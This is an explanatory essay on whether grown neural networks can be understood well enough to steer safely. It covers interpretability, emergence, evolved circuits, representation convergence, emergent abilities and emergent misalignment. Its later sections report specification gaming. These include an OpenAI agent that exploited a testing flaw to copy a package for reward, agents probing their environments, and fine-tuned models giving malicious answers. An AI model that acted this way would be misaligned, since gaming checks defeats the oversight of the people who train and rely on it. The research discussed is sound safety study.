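# Whether intelligence grown from artificial parts can be understood well enough to be steered safely

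## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no person chose. Engineers write the procedure that sets those numbers and can print out every one, but in most cases they cannot say why a system gave one answer and not another, or what it will do in a situation that nobody has tried. Researchers study this problem in two ways. Some look inside a network for the computations behind its behaviour, which is called interpretability research, while others use behavioural testing, which judges a network only by its outputs on chosen inputs. It is an open question whether the two together let people understand such systems well enough to steer them safely, partly because "understand" and "well enough" can each mean several things.

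### Neurons, weights and layers

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes some numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function keeps positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a neuron with two inputs, weights of 0.5 and −0.8, and a bias of 0.1. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the sum is

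$$0.5 \times 2 - 0.8 \times 1 + 0.1 = 0.3$$

and the neuron's output, or activation, is 0.3. Raise the second input to 2 and the sum falls to −0.5, so the activation is 0. The weights stay the same from one input to the next. The activations change every time.

A layer is a set of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel, and a network stacks layers so that the outputs of one become the inputs of the next. Most current language models arrange their layers in a design called the transformer, which cuts text into word-pieces and turns each piece into a long list of numbers. Every layer takes these lists as input and adds its own output to them. The running total for each word-piece is called the residual stream.

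A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text: in "the river bank", it can carry something about "river" to the position of "bank". The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, is a block of ordinary neurons that works on one position at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole step as a sum, leaving out a rescaling operation:

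$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream before layer $\ell$, $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output, and $h_\ell$ is the stream after the whole layer. The survey takes this picture from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It matters for interpretability because the stream is a sum, so a researcher can ask how much each component contributed to the final result. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a probability for every possible next word-piece.

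### Training as growth

Training sets the weights by repeated correction. Suppose the neuron above should have output 0.5 but gave 0.3. Calculus shows which way to move each weight to shrink the squared error. Here the first weight should move twice as far as the second, because its input was twice as large. A small step in that direction takes the weights to 0.54 and −0.78 and the bias to 0.12. This raises the output to 0.42, and another step brings it closer to 0.5.

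Training a language model means adjusting billions of weights at once to reduce its error over an enormous amount of text. The error is large when the model gave a low probability to the word-piece that came next. Later rounds of training reward answers that people, or other programs, rate highly. Nobody writes down how to summarise a contract or fix a bug. The designers choose a measure of error and a way of reducing it, and they get whatever arrangement of weights brings the error down.

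Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that designers set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. He compares the work to growing a plant, where the grower picks the species and supplies water, sunlight and a trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. He credits Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, with the saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built".

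Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are far more pessimistic than Amodei and argue that building superhuman AI with present methods would kill everyone, make the same distinction. In *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, a page of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to their book, they observe that people understand how the computers work but mostly don't know what the activations mean.

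Alan Turing (1950) proposed that, instead of programming an adult mind, engineers might program something like a child's and then educate it, partly through reward and punishment. A punishment signal would make the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward would make them more likely. Turing had tried this on a simple machine of his own, without much success. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behavior to some extent. In ordinary computing, he noted, the aim is instead to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

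### Behaviour that follows from the parts

Scientists often know all the parts of a system without understanding the whole. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that knowing them is enough to work out how large things behave. His best example was superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in certain cold materials. Physicists took thirty years to explain it after they had all the laws they needed. Anderson expected that building up the whole from its parts would be nearly impossible, but that taking it apart might be possible and fruitful. This is mildly encouraging for interpretability, which starts from a finished network and takes it apart.

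The general name for this is emergence, which the philosopher Mark Bedau defined precisely in *Weak Emergence* (1997). A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the starting conditions and the rule that governs the parts, but can be derived only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. "Weak" distinguishes this from the idea that a whole has causal powers beyond those of its parts, which Bedau finds "uncomfortably like magic".

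His main illustration is the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of its neighbours are alive. These two rules determine every step that follows from a starting pattern. Yet for a pattern of five living cells called the R pentomino, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it. It throws off smaller moving patterns and settles down after 1,103 steps.

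Nobody can work out a language model's final weights from the data and training rule without running the training, or most of its answers from the weights without running the model. It is unclear whether either case is weak emergence in Bedau's strict sense. His definition requires that no shortcut exists, even one that people could never find, and nobody has shown this for a trained network. So it is safer to use "emergence" in a looser sense, for behaviour that follows from the parts but is hard to derive from a description of them.

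Interpretability depends on a network's behaviour having a description shorter than the full record of what the network did. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Nora Berenstain objects to Bedau's definition of emergence, arguing that the need to simulate a system is not enough. She argues that the system's large-scale states must also be compressible, meaning that they have such a shorter description. If a network's behaviour had none, the only complete account of it would be the network itself, and reading that would not help anyone understand it.

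### Explaining, predicting and steering

Understanding a system might mean being able to explain what it did, predict what it will do, or steer it towards doing something else. People often have some of these abilities without the others.

Turing's teacher can predict without explaining. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, also from *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the example of a mother who predicts her child's behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain do, though she has no model of the brain herself. In a more exact example, from the Game of Life, Bedau points out that an observer who runs many random grids can measure how often a glider, a small pattern that crawls diagonally across the grid, soon appears. The observer gets a reliable statistical law without deriving it. But the law describes random grids in general and, like average scores on a test of an AI system, gives only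 odds for a particular case.

People can also explain something without being able to predict what it will do. Chemists know what fire is and why it happens, but nobody can look at a log and predict which fragment will be the first ember to float off. The R pentomino is an even clearer example, because two sentences can fully explain everything it does.

Much of engineering began with people steering things they could not explain. The newsletter Hyperdimensional gives the example of steam engines, which worked long before thermodynamics explained them, and describes AI developers as working in a similar way, prodding a model and watching what it does without really knowing why a given prod worked. Developers can also change the behaviour they were targeting but fail to predict what else will change. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour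 makes it behave badly in unrelated areas.

Astronomers can explain an eclipse and predict it to the second, but they cannot change it. Similarly, Barez and colleagues warn that finding the mechanism behind a neural network's behaviour, and confirming it by experiment, does not guarantee control over that behaviour. Other components may take over when researchers disable the one they found, and a fix that works in one model may not work in another. They call the common assumption that mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems "largely untested".

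Explanation still matters because two models can give the same answers on every test while computing them differently, one by a sound method and the other by a shortcut that happens to work on the test questions. We can't tell them apart from their past behaviour until conditions change and the shortcut fails, but knowing how each model computes its answers might let us do so earlier.

### Four tests of "well enough"

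Researchers have no agreed standard for how much understanding safe steering requires. The four tests below are a way to weigh the evidence, and none of the works named here presents them in this form.

1. Can people predict what the system will do on inputs unlike those they have tried?
2. Can they find a fault when nobody knows that there is one?
3. Can they change one behaviour and know beforehand what else will change?
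4. Can they put a ceiling on how often the system will fail seriously?

Unfamiliar inputs come first because a model's response to them is harder to predict than its response to a question it has already answered. People use these systems in ways that no tester thought of, and the shortcut in the previous example causes harm in those cases.

Finding unknown faults is much harder than confirming suspected ones. A researcher who suspects a particular fault can collect examples of it, build a detector and measure how often the detector is right. A researcher looking for unknown faults has no examples to start from. Clean test results don't rule these faults out, because behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent, as Barez and colleagues note. If the fault is dishonesty, the model's outputs are also poor evidence. Amodei compares questioning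 a model about deception to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The way he answers may be informative, but it would not be reliable evidence.

The test on side effects allows for imperfect tools. Developers can accept a method that makes a model a little less fluent if they know about the loss before release, but they cannot plan for an intervention that fixes one fault and introduces another without their noticing.

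A limit on how often a system can fail is a stronger guarantee than a record with no failures. If a system handles a hundred million requests a day and fails seriously once in a million, most testers would never see a failure, but about a hundred would still happen every day. The acceptable limit depends on the use, and a recipe assistant can be allowed to fail more often than software that controls a power station. Amodei writes that people do not use AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour, and a few mistakes could be very harmful.

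None of the four requires an explanation for its own sake. Some settings do, such as mortgage assessment, Amodei's example, where the law requires decisions to be explainable. For steering safely, an account of a network's insides is useful only to the extent that it helps with at least one of the four, though an account that helps with none of them may still be good science.

### Urgent and achievable, or possible only in principle

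Amodei makes the best-known case for optimism. He argues that many of AI's risks arise because developers cannot see how models work inside, so they cannot rule out hidden aims or block every trick for getting around a model's safeguards. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would be highly likely to detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. Developers would scan a model, try to correct any problems and scan it again. Of the four tests, this proposal mainly addresses the one about finding unknown faults. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and set Anthropic a nearer goal, for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

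Amodei thought that AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, but he expected the scanner five to ten years after his essay, between 2030 and 2035. If both guesses are right, the scanner could come years after the systems that most need it, a problem he acknowledges. He calls this a race, and proposes more research, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. He believes the controls could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they might use for interpretability, though that would cover only some of the gap. He also openly states a commercial interest, since Anthropic means to sell interpretability as an advantage over its competitors.

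Researchers disagree about how much inspecting a network can reveal. Hyperdimensional quotes Olah's worry that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", and reports a recent claim by Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire AI, that individual neurons are much more readable than the field had supposed.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Amodei that people can understand intelligence. In If Anyone Builds It, they point out that scientists have often been wrong to declare things unknowable, with life as the standard example. They also argue that the same kind of brain that chipped handaxes went on to design nuclear reactors, which suggests that intelligence relies on common principles rather than a separate trick for each task. Their third argument is that the makers of Deep Blue, a chess program that beats people, fully understood it because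 they wrote it by hand. This argument is weaker than it looks, because it shows that a program that is superhuman at one game can be understood but leaves open whether anything as general as a language model could be.

Their doubt is about the systems companies are actually growing. They argue that a language model is so large that the machinery for a single behaviour might sit in a thousand places, each there for its own accidental reason. There may then be no description of how the model works that is both complete and short, which makes Berenstain's condition a practical problem. They do not claim to know this, and they accept that scientists may one day understand ChatGPT. But they think humanity is nowhere near a mature science of intelligence, and they would stop the race to superintelligence before trying to develop that science. Amodei, who believes nobody can stop the technology,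 would keep building and try to understand the resulting systems in time.

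## What changes when the parts are not biological

Amodei and his critics agree that nobody yet understands the AI systems that companies are growing. One possible reason is that these systems run on silicon, while brains consist of living cells. A strange material might behave strangely, as it did in at least one famous experiment.

### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, presented an electronic circuit that nobody had designed. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he evolved it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. He used only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 grid of cells, each of which can perform a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits set what each of those 100 cells did and where its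 signals went.

The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. This is easy for a circuit with a clock, but Thompson supplied no clock or other timing component. The cells respond within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, so the circuit had to measure a signal far slower than its parts, and many people thought it could not work.

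Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one into the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage. Strings scored higher when this voltage differed more between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation, and offspring of the existing strings filled the other 49 places. Better strings were more likely to become parents, and each offspring had two or three random changes on average.

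None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best one produced a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. The output looked right by generation 3,500, and the last occasional errors disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered. His program froze cells at a constant value, one after another, and kept each freeze that did no harm. This left a working circuit of only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output. One did not send its result to any other cell, yet freezing it badly damaged the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

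This was surprising because engineers treat these cells as logic gates that are either on or off. Each gate is a group of transistors whose voltage varies continuously, and designers follow strict rules to keep the on-or-off description accurate. Selection imposed no such rules and favored the right output however the circuit produced it, including by physical effects that the description leaves out. Partway through the run, the voltages followed patterns that Thompson says "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

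The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree range that the chip had experienced during the run, centred on about 31°C. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output was no longer steady for one of the tones. When he loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip, the circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score, though another came within 0.1% of perfect. A hundred more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same type.

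Investigators later explained much of the circuit but not how it measured time. Its output responded to the length of a pulse within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, although every internal signal that they checked had stayed constant during the pulse. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. Even without a full explanation, the investigators could tell that the circuit was very unlikely to drift into failure during a long run, because every pulse returned its logic to the same fixed state.

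### What digital hardware makes possible

Training, like Thompson's selection, rewards results and leaves the method open. But a modern network cannot depend on the physical quirks of its hardware as his circuit did. It is a set of numbers and a list of operations on them, and the chips that run it work as designed. The same network can run on different chips, in a hot room or a cold one. Stray coupling between neighbouring transistors would be a hardware fault, and engineers would fix it. Rounding can differ slightly when machines add numbers in a different order, but engineers can prevent this by fixing the order.

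A researcher can read every weight and activation in an artificial neural network. She can also copy the network, run the copy on the same input a thousand times, change one activation partway through a run, and see exactly what difference the change makes.

Researchers can return an artificial network to its earlier state and repeat an experiment, but neuroscientists cannot do this with a brain. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) noted that most brain recordings at the time covered hundreds of cells for tens of minutes. Neurons also behave partly at random, and even a perfect map of their connections would not show what each connection does. If a researcher damages one area of a brain, others may take over its work.

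### Complete data about a simple chip

Many neuroscientists hope that more data will solve their problem. Jonas and Kording tested this by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a system for which they had all the data. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor found in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed it under a microscope and reconstructed it as a simulation with 3,510 transistors. The simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They used it to start up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, which they treated as three behaviours of an animal.

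One experiment, modeled on how neuroscientists study brain damage, disabled each transistor in turn by jamming it in the "on" position and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 186 stopped exactly one game. The chip's transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a game fails if it needs the operation that was disabled. The chip therefore has no transistors specific to *Donkey Kong*, although the results could be misread that way.

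The other methods also found patterns, some of them real:

| Method | What it returned | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with screen brightness | A few transistors that seemed tuned to brightness | Those transistors have no direct role in setting it |
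| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms much like those of brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | Some correct influences, one missing and one false | The true influences are known from the design |
| Compressing all activity into six signals | Signals that tracked the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Both are real but explain little of how the chip processes information |

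Electrical engineering students learn to describe a processor differently. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers from its registers to a unit that adds them, and stores the result. The adder is made of gates, which are made of transistors. None of the methods produced anything like this description. The simulation could already predict every step of the chip's behaviour, but Jonas and Kording lacked a way to group thousands of events into a few meaningful parts.

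Complete access still has value. Jonas and Kording's study used standard methods with little adaptation, and it recorded the chip only while games were loading. They say they would have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, and that they could have looked for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Researchers who study language models can often simplify the task in this way, because they choose the inputs and can change a single word. Looking for known parts is harder, since nobody knows beforehand which parts a trained network contains, or whether it divides into parts at all.

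### Building and analysing

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg argued in his 1984 book *Vehicles* that it is much easier to invent a machine than to figure out from its behaviour how it works. He called this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. One of his imaginary vehicles has two light sensors at the front and a motor on each back wheel. If each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, the vehicle turns towards a lamp and speeds up, as if attacking it. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, the vehicle turns away. Either design needs only two wires between sensors and motors. Someone who only watches the vehicles might think they feel hatred and fear, because many different mechanisms could produce the same movements.

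Braitenberg's vehicles are thought experiments, simple enough that anyone who opened one could understand it by looking at its two wires. The 6502 microprocessor is too large to understand this way, but its designers knew how it worked because they had divided it into parts themselves. Training removes this advantage because the builder gets a working machine without inventing its mechanism, and then faces the same difficult analysis as everyone else.

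Thompson's circuit and the 6502 are both silicon, yet engineers fully understand the processor, with its 3,510 transistors, and not the circuit, with its 32 cells. Thompson explains that human designs are easier to follow because designers break a system into small parts, limit how the parts can affect one another, and repeat this at larger scales. They could not design the system otherwise. Selection can produce a working circuit without this structure, and Thompson's was full of feedback loops with no clear modules. Some of the difficulty was physical, since the timing effect depended on the chip. But modern neural networks have no such hidden physics, and they are still hard to understand. This suggests that the main obstacle is how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. Jonas and Kording extend the argument to the brain, which may be hard to understand for the same reason if it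 learns in anything like the way neural networks are trained.

### Whether networks arrive at familiar representations

A system that nobody designed might still organise itself in a recognisable way. If networks tended to settle on the same internal picture of the world, especially one that people share, researchers would have some idea of what to look for. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed a version of this idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge on a common model of reality, whether they learned from text, images or something else.

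Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with captions. For each picture, a vision model picks out the ten pictures it represents most similarly. A language model does the same for the captions. The score for picture $i$ is the share of the choices that match:

$$s_i = \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Here $k$ is 10, and each $N_k(i)$ is one model's set of ten neighbours. If the two sets share three neighbours, the score is 0.3. Two unrelated models would average about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models agreed more with vision models.

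*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that this agreement is coarse. A vision model and a language model that scored 0.135 on the original pictures scored 0.008 when they could choose neighbours from among 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a huge one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they do not match. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data did not show this drop. The low score is still far above chance, but Koepke and colleagues argue that a truly shared representation would agree on fine details, not just broad categories. They also found that the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models weakens among recent models.

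A second, statistical criticism comes from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026): larger networks can look more alike by chance. Some measures of similarity rise when a network uses longer lists of numbers, even if the two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one network has 30 layers and the other has 40, they are reporting the best of 1,200 scores, some of which will be high by chance. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffling could produce.

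After the correction, most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues doubt that even this match is local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the collection, so "near" may mean little more than "in the same category".

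More recent work partly supports the original claim. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with a vision model. On pictures with detailed captions written by people, the language models that did better on a general-knowledge exam also agreed more with the vision model, with a correlation of 0.66. On two collections with short, noisy captions, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.26. Cutting the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so length was not the main reason for the difference. Agreement with the vision model was not significantly correlated with skill at mathematical word problems, so it may reflect factual knowledge more than reasoning. Agreement between image and text models reached just over 0.3 on the best captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models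 of the same kind. But each test used only 1,024 picture-caption pairs, so these results do not answer the objection about fine detail.

Convergence may also depend on how a network learns. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers a proof for joint-embedding predictive architectures, networks that learn by predicting the representation of one observation from another. If every training pair shows two observations of the same scene, networks trained separately on text and images reach the same representation, up to a rotation. Ordinary language models learn to predict the next word-piece, so the proof does not cover them. In the paper's experiments, the representations of a text network of this kind with 109 million parameters matched those of two image models more closely than any tested language model's did, including one with 72 billion parameters.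 Making language models bigger therefore looks like a slow and perhaps unreliable way to reach a shared representation.

None of these scores establishes what a representation means within the network that uses it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the hypothesis risks mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. Suppose part of a network becomes active for dogs and also for foxes at dusk. It might represent dogs and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent a category that has no name in English. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Correlation alone cannot settle it, so researchers would also have to find out what the network uses the activity for. Correlation can mislead, as it did with the transistors that seemed tuned to screen brightness but had no direct role in setting it.

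Barez and colleagues distinguish the claim that different networks use similar algorithms from the claim that they also represent information in the same way. They find good support for the first, from patterns and circuits that recur across models, and weaker support for the second. If only the algorithms recur, a complete account of one model might not carry over to the next, and researchers would have to redo much of the work.

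Comparisons with the brain raise similar doubts. In a typical study, volunteers read sentences while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity, and a language model processes the same sentences. Researchers fit a formula that predicts the recordings from the model's activations, then test it on sentences not used in the fitting. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best models predicted nearly all the variation in the recordings that was not noise. Others, including Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla in 2025, have extended the Platonic hypothesis to human vision.

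It is hard to know what such success means. Gröger and colleagues cite earlier findings that the choice of similarity measure can change which model seems most like the brain, and that a formula with very many inputs can score well even if the model is not brain-like. Researchers here also commonly search all the layers for the best match, which favours deeper models for the reason already given. A language model could therefore predict brain activity well because the model and the brain both respond to a sentence's topic and grammar, even if they process them in quite different ways.

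## How trained systems come to do things nobody intended

Reading everything a network represents would not be enough to tell researchers what it will do. Training can find methods that surprise the people who set it up, as the evolution of Thompson's circuit did. This happens in at least four ways. A system can score well without doing what its designers wanted. An ability can be absent in small models but appear in large ones. Training on one subject can change how a model behaves on all the others. Many copies of a model can together do things that one copy would be very unlikely to do alone. In each case the designers knew something useful beforehand, but seldom what they needed to know.

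### High scores for the wrong thing

In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk. Each creature was a set of connected blocks with a small neural network driving its joints, and both the body and the network could change between generations. Sims scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop legs or wriggle like snakes, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to go further.

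Falling scores well because it moves a tall body's centre a long way sideways. If a rigid pole 20 metres tall topples over, its centre moves 10 metres sideways, which averages one metre per second over ten seconds. A taller pole scores higher, and neither needs muscles or a sense of balance.

Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before the scoring began. Such fixes don't always work. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, scoring each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some became tall towers that never moved. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures then seemed to jump almost ten times as high. When he watched them, he saw that they were a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

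Both stories come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects 32 first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated organisms. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what people meant to select for and what they did select for. They asked specifically for surprising stories, so the collection can't show how often experiments go wrong this way.

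The same thing happens with ordinary software. GenProg repairs other programs by evolution, favouring candidates that pass more tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers that could be out of order. The researchers had written their tests with human programmers in mind, and no human programmer would submit a sorter that discarded its input. A second check, that the output contained exactly the numbers in the input, would have ruled this out.

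In all these cases, the score matched the goal for the solutions the designer had imagined, but the search also covered others, and it tended to reach an easy solution before a good one. Experts are especially likely to leave out rules that seem too obvious to write down. For example, one evolved lens system was twice as good as earlier designs by the formal specification, but it included a lens more than 20 metres thick.

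Companies now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outcome of a task and leaves it to find the steps. The model often works as an agent, which can run programs and take many actions in a row. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to recreate a software package. The agent found an unknown flaw in its testing interface, reached the original package, copied it and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent had questioned whether this was allowed, then moved on with the words "We just need solve. Fine."

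OpenAI later found that this kind of complex cheating had become more common during a training run, and that the training had reinforced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents increasingly probed their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken.

OpenAI knew about the general danger. It cites a decade-old example in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. It had invested heavily in finding such cheats but did not know about this particular flaw. Predicting the exact cheat would have required a nearly complete list of the ways to earn a high score, and the training was itself a search for those ways.

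Noticing the trend was a more realistic aim, because the agents wrote out much of their reasoning. But when OpenAI's researchers later measured it, they used a monitor they had improved using what they learned from the investigation. Lehman and colleagues' warning about hindsight bias, the habit of judging an event more predictable once it has happened, applies here too. Designers can reasonably expect some cheating, but they are much worse at predicting what form it will take.

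### Abilities that seem to arrive suddenly

Besides cheating at tasks its designers chose, a model may become able to do things nobody was training it to do when it is made larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted just by extending the trend from the smaller models. Unlike Bedau's idea of emergence, this one compares models of different sizes and leaves aside whether a model's behaviour can be derived from its parts. If such abilities are common, a company could train a bigger model and find that it had a dangerous skill that the previous model had shown no sign of.

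Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness may come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a correct answer is ten word-pieces long and that the model earns credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each piece right with probability $p$, and mistakes on different pieces are independent, then

$$P(\text{whole answer right}) = p^{10}$$

| Each piece right | Whole answer right |
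|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

On a test of 100 questions that each require ten correct pieces, a model that gets half the pieces right will nearly always score zero, so it will seem to lack the ability altogether. Improvement is also nearly invisible at that level. If $p$ is the accuracy per piece, the slope of the score is $10p^9$, so one more percentage point of accuracy adds about 0.02 points to the score when $p$ is 50%, and almost 4 points when $p$ is 90%. With steady progress on the pieces, the score therefore stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises sharply.

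The formula is a simplification. A model that gets the start of an answer wrong will often get the rest wrong too, and when mistakes cluster like this, whole answers are right more often than $p^{10}$. This clustering makes the curve bend less sharply but doesn't straighten it.

The arithmetic shows that smooth progress can look abrupt, but researchers have to measure each ability to find out whether progress on its pieces is actually smooth. All-or-nothing scoring is also often appropriate. An account number with nine correct digits out of ten is useless, and a program with one wrong character may not run, so the leap is real for the user.

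Forecasting is difficult even when the pieces improve smoothly. Suppose a company predicts that its next model will get 90% of the pieces right, give or take five points. Its prediction for whole answers then ranges from about 20% to about 60%, so it may not be able to tell whether the skill will be usable.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes these abilities as hard to predict from smaller models, but also asks whether they really exist. Its main discussion covers papers found by searching for the phrase "emergent abilities", which may favour researchers who accept the idea. The survey also describes BIG-Bench, an early collection of tests, whose makers proposed separate indicators called "linearity" and "breakthroughness". Separate indicators make sense if some abilities improve steadily and others in jumps, and there is little reason to expect all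 abilities to follow one pattern.

Before training a larger model, designers know how big it will be and how much data it will see, and Wei and colleagues accept that performance on many tasks improves predictably with scale. To predict a particular skill, designers would also need scores for each part of smaller models' answers, which might show progress long before any whole answer was correct. They can make such a prediction only for a skill that someone has thought to test.

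### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Emergent Misalignment* showed that designers can't always predict the results of fine-tuning, even though they can read every example.

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python programming help, each paired with code that contained a security weakness. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives the original rate of such answers as roughly 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

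Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

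Fine-tuning on wrong answers produced this effect in every subject, and fine-tuning on correct answers did not, so fine-tuning alone can't be the cause. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the bad examples must do more than undo safety training.

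The new model may have copied traces of a malicious character from the wrong answers, which a language model had written on instruction. To check this, Wang and colleagues trained another model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning, giving it only a score that was higher for inaccurate answers. It too became misaligned in many of the subjects they tried.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) independently tested two OpenAI models and two Qwen models. They fine-tuned each on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Then they asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had GPT-4o rate the answers' alignment from 0 to 100.

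| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
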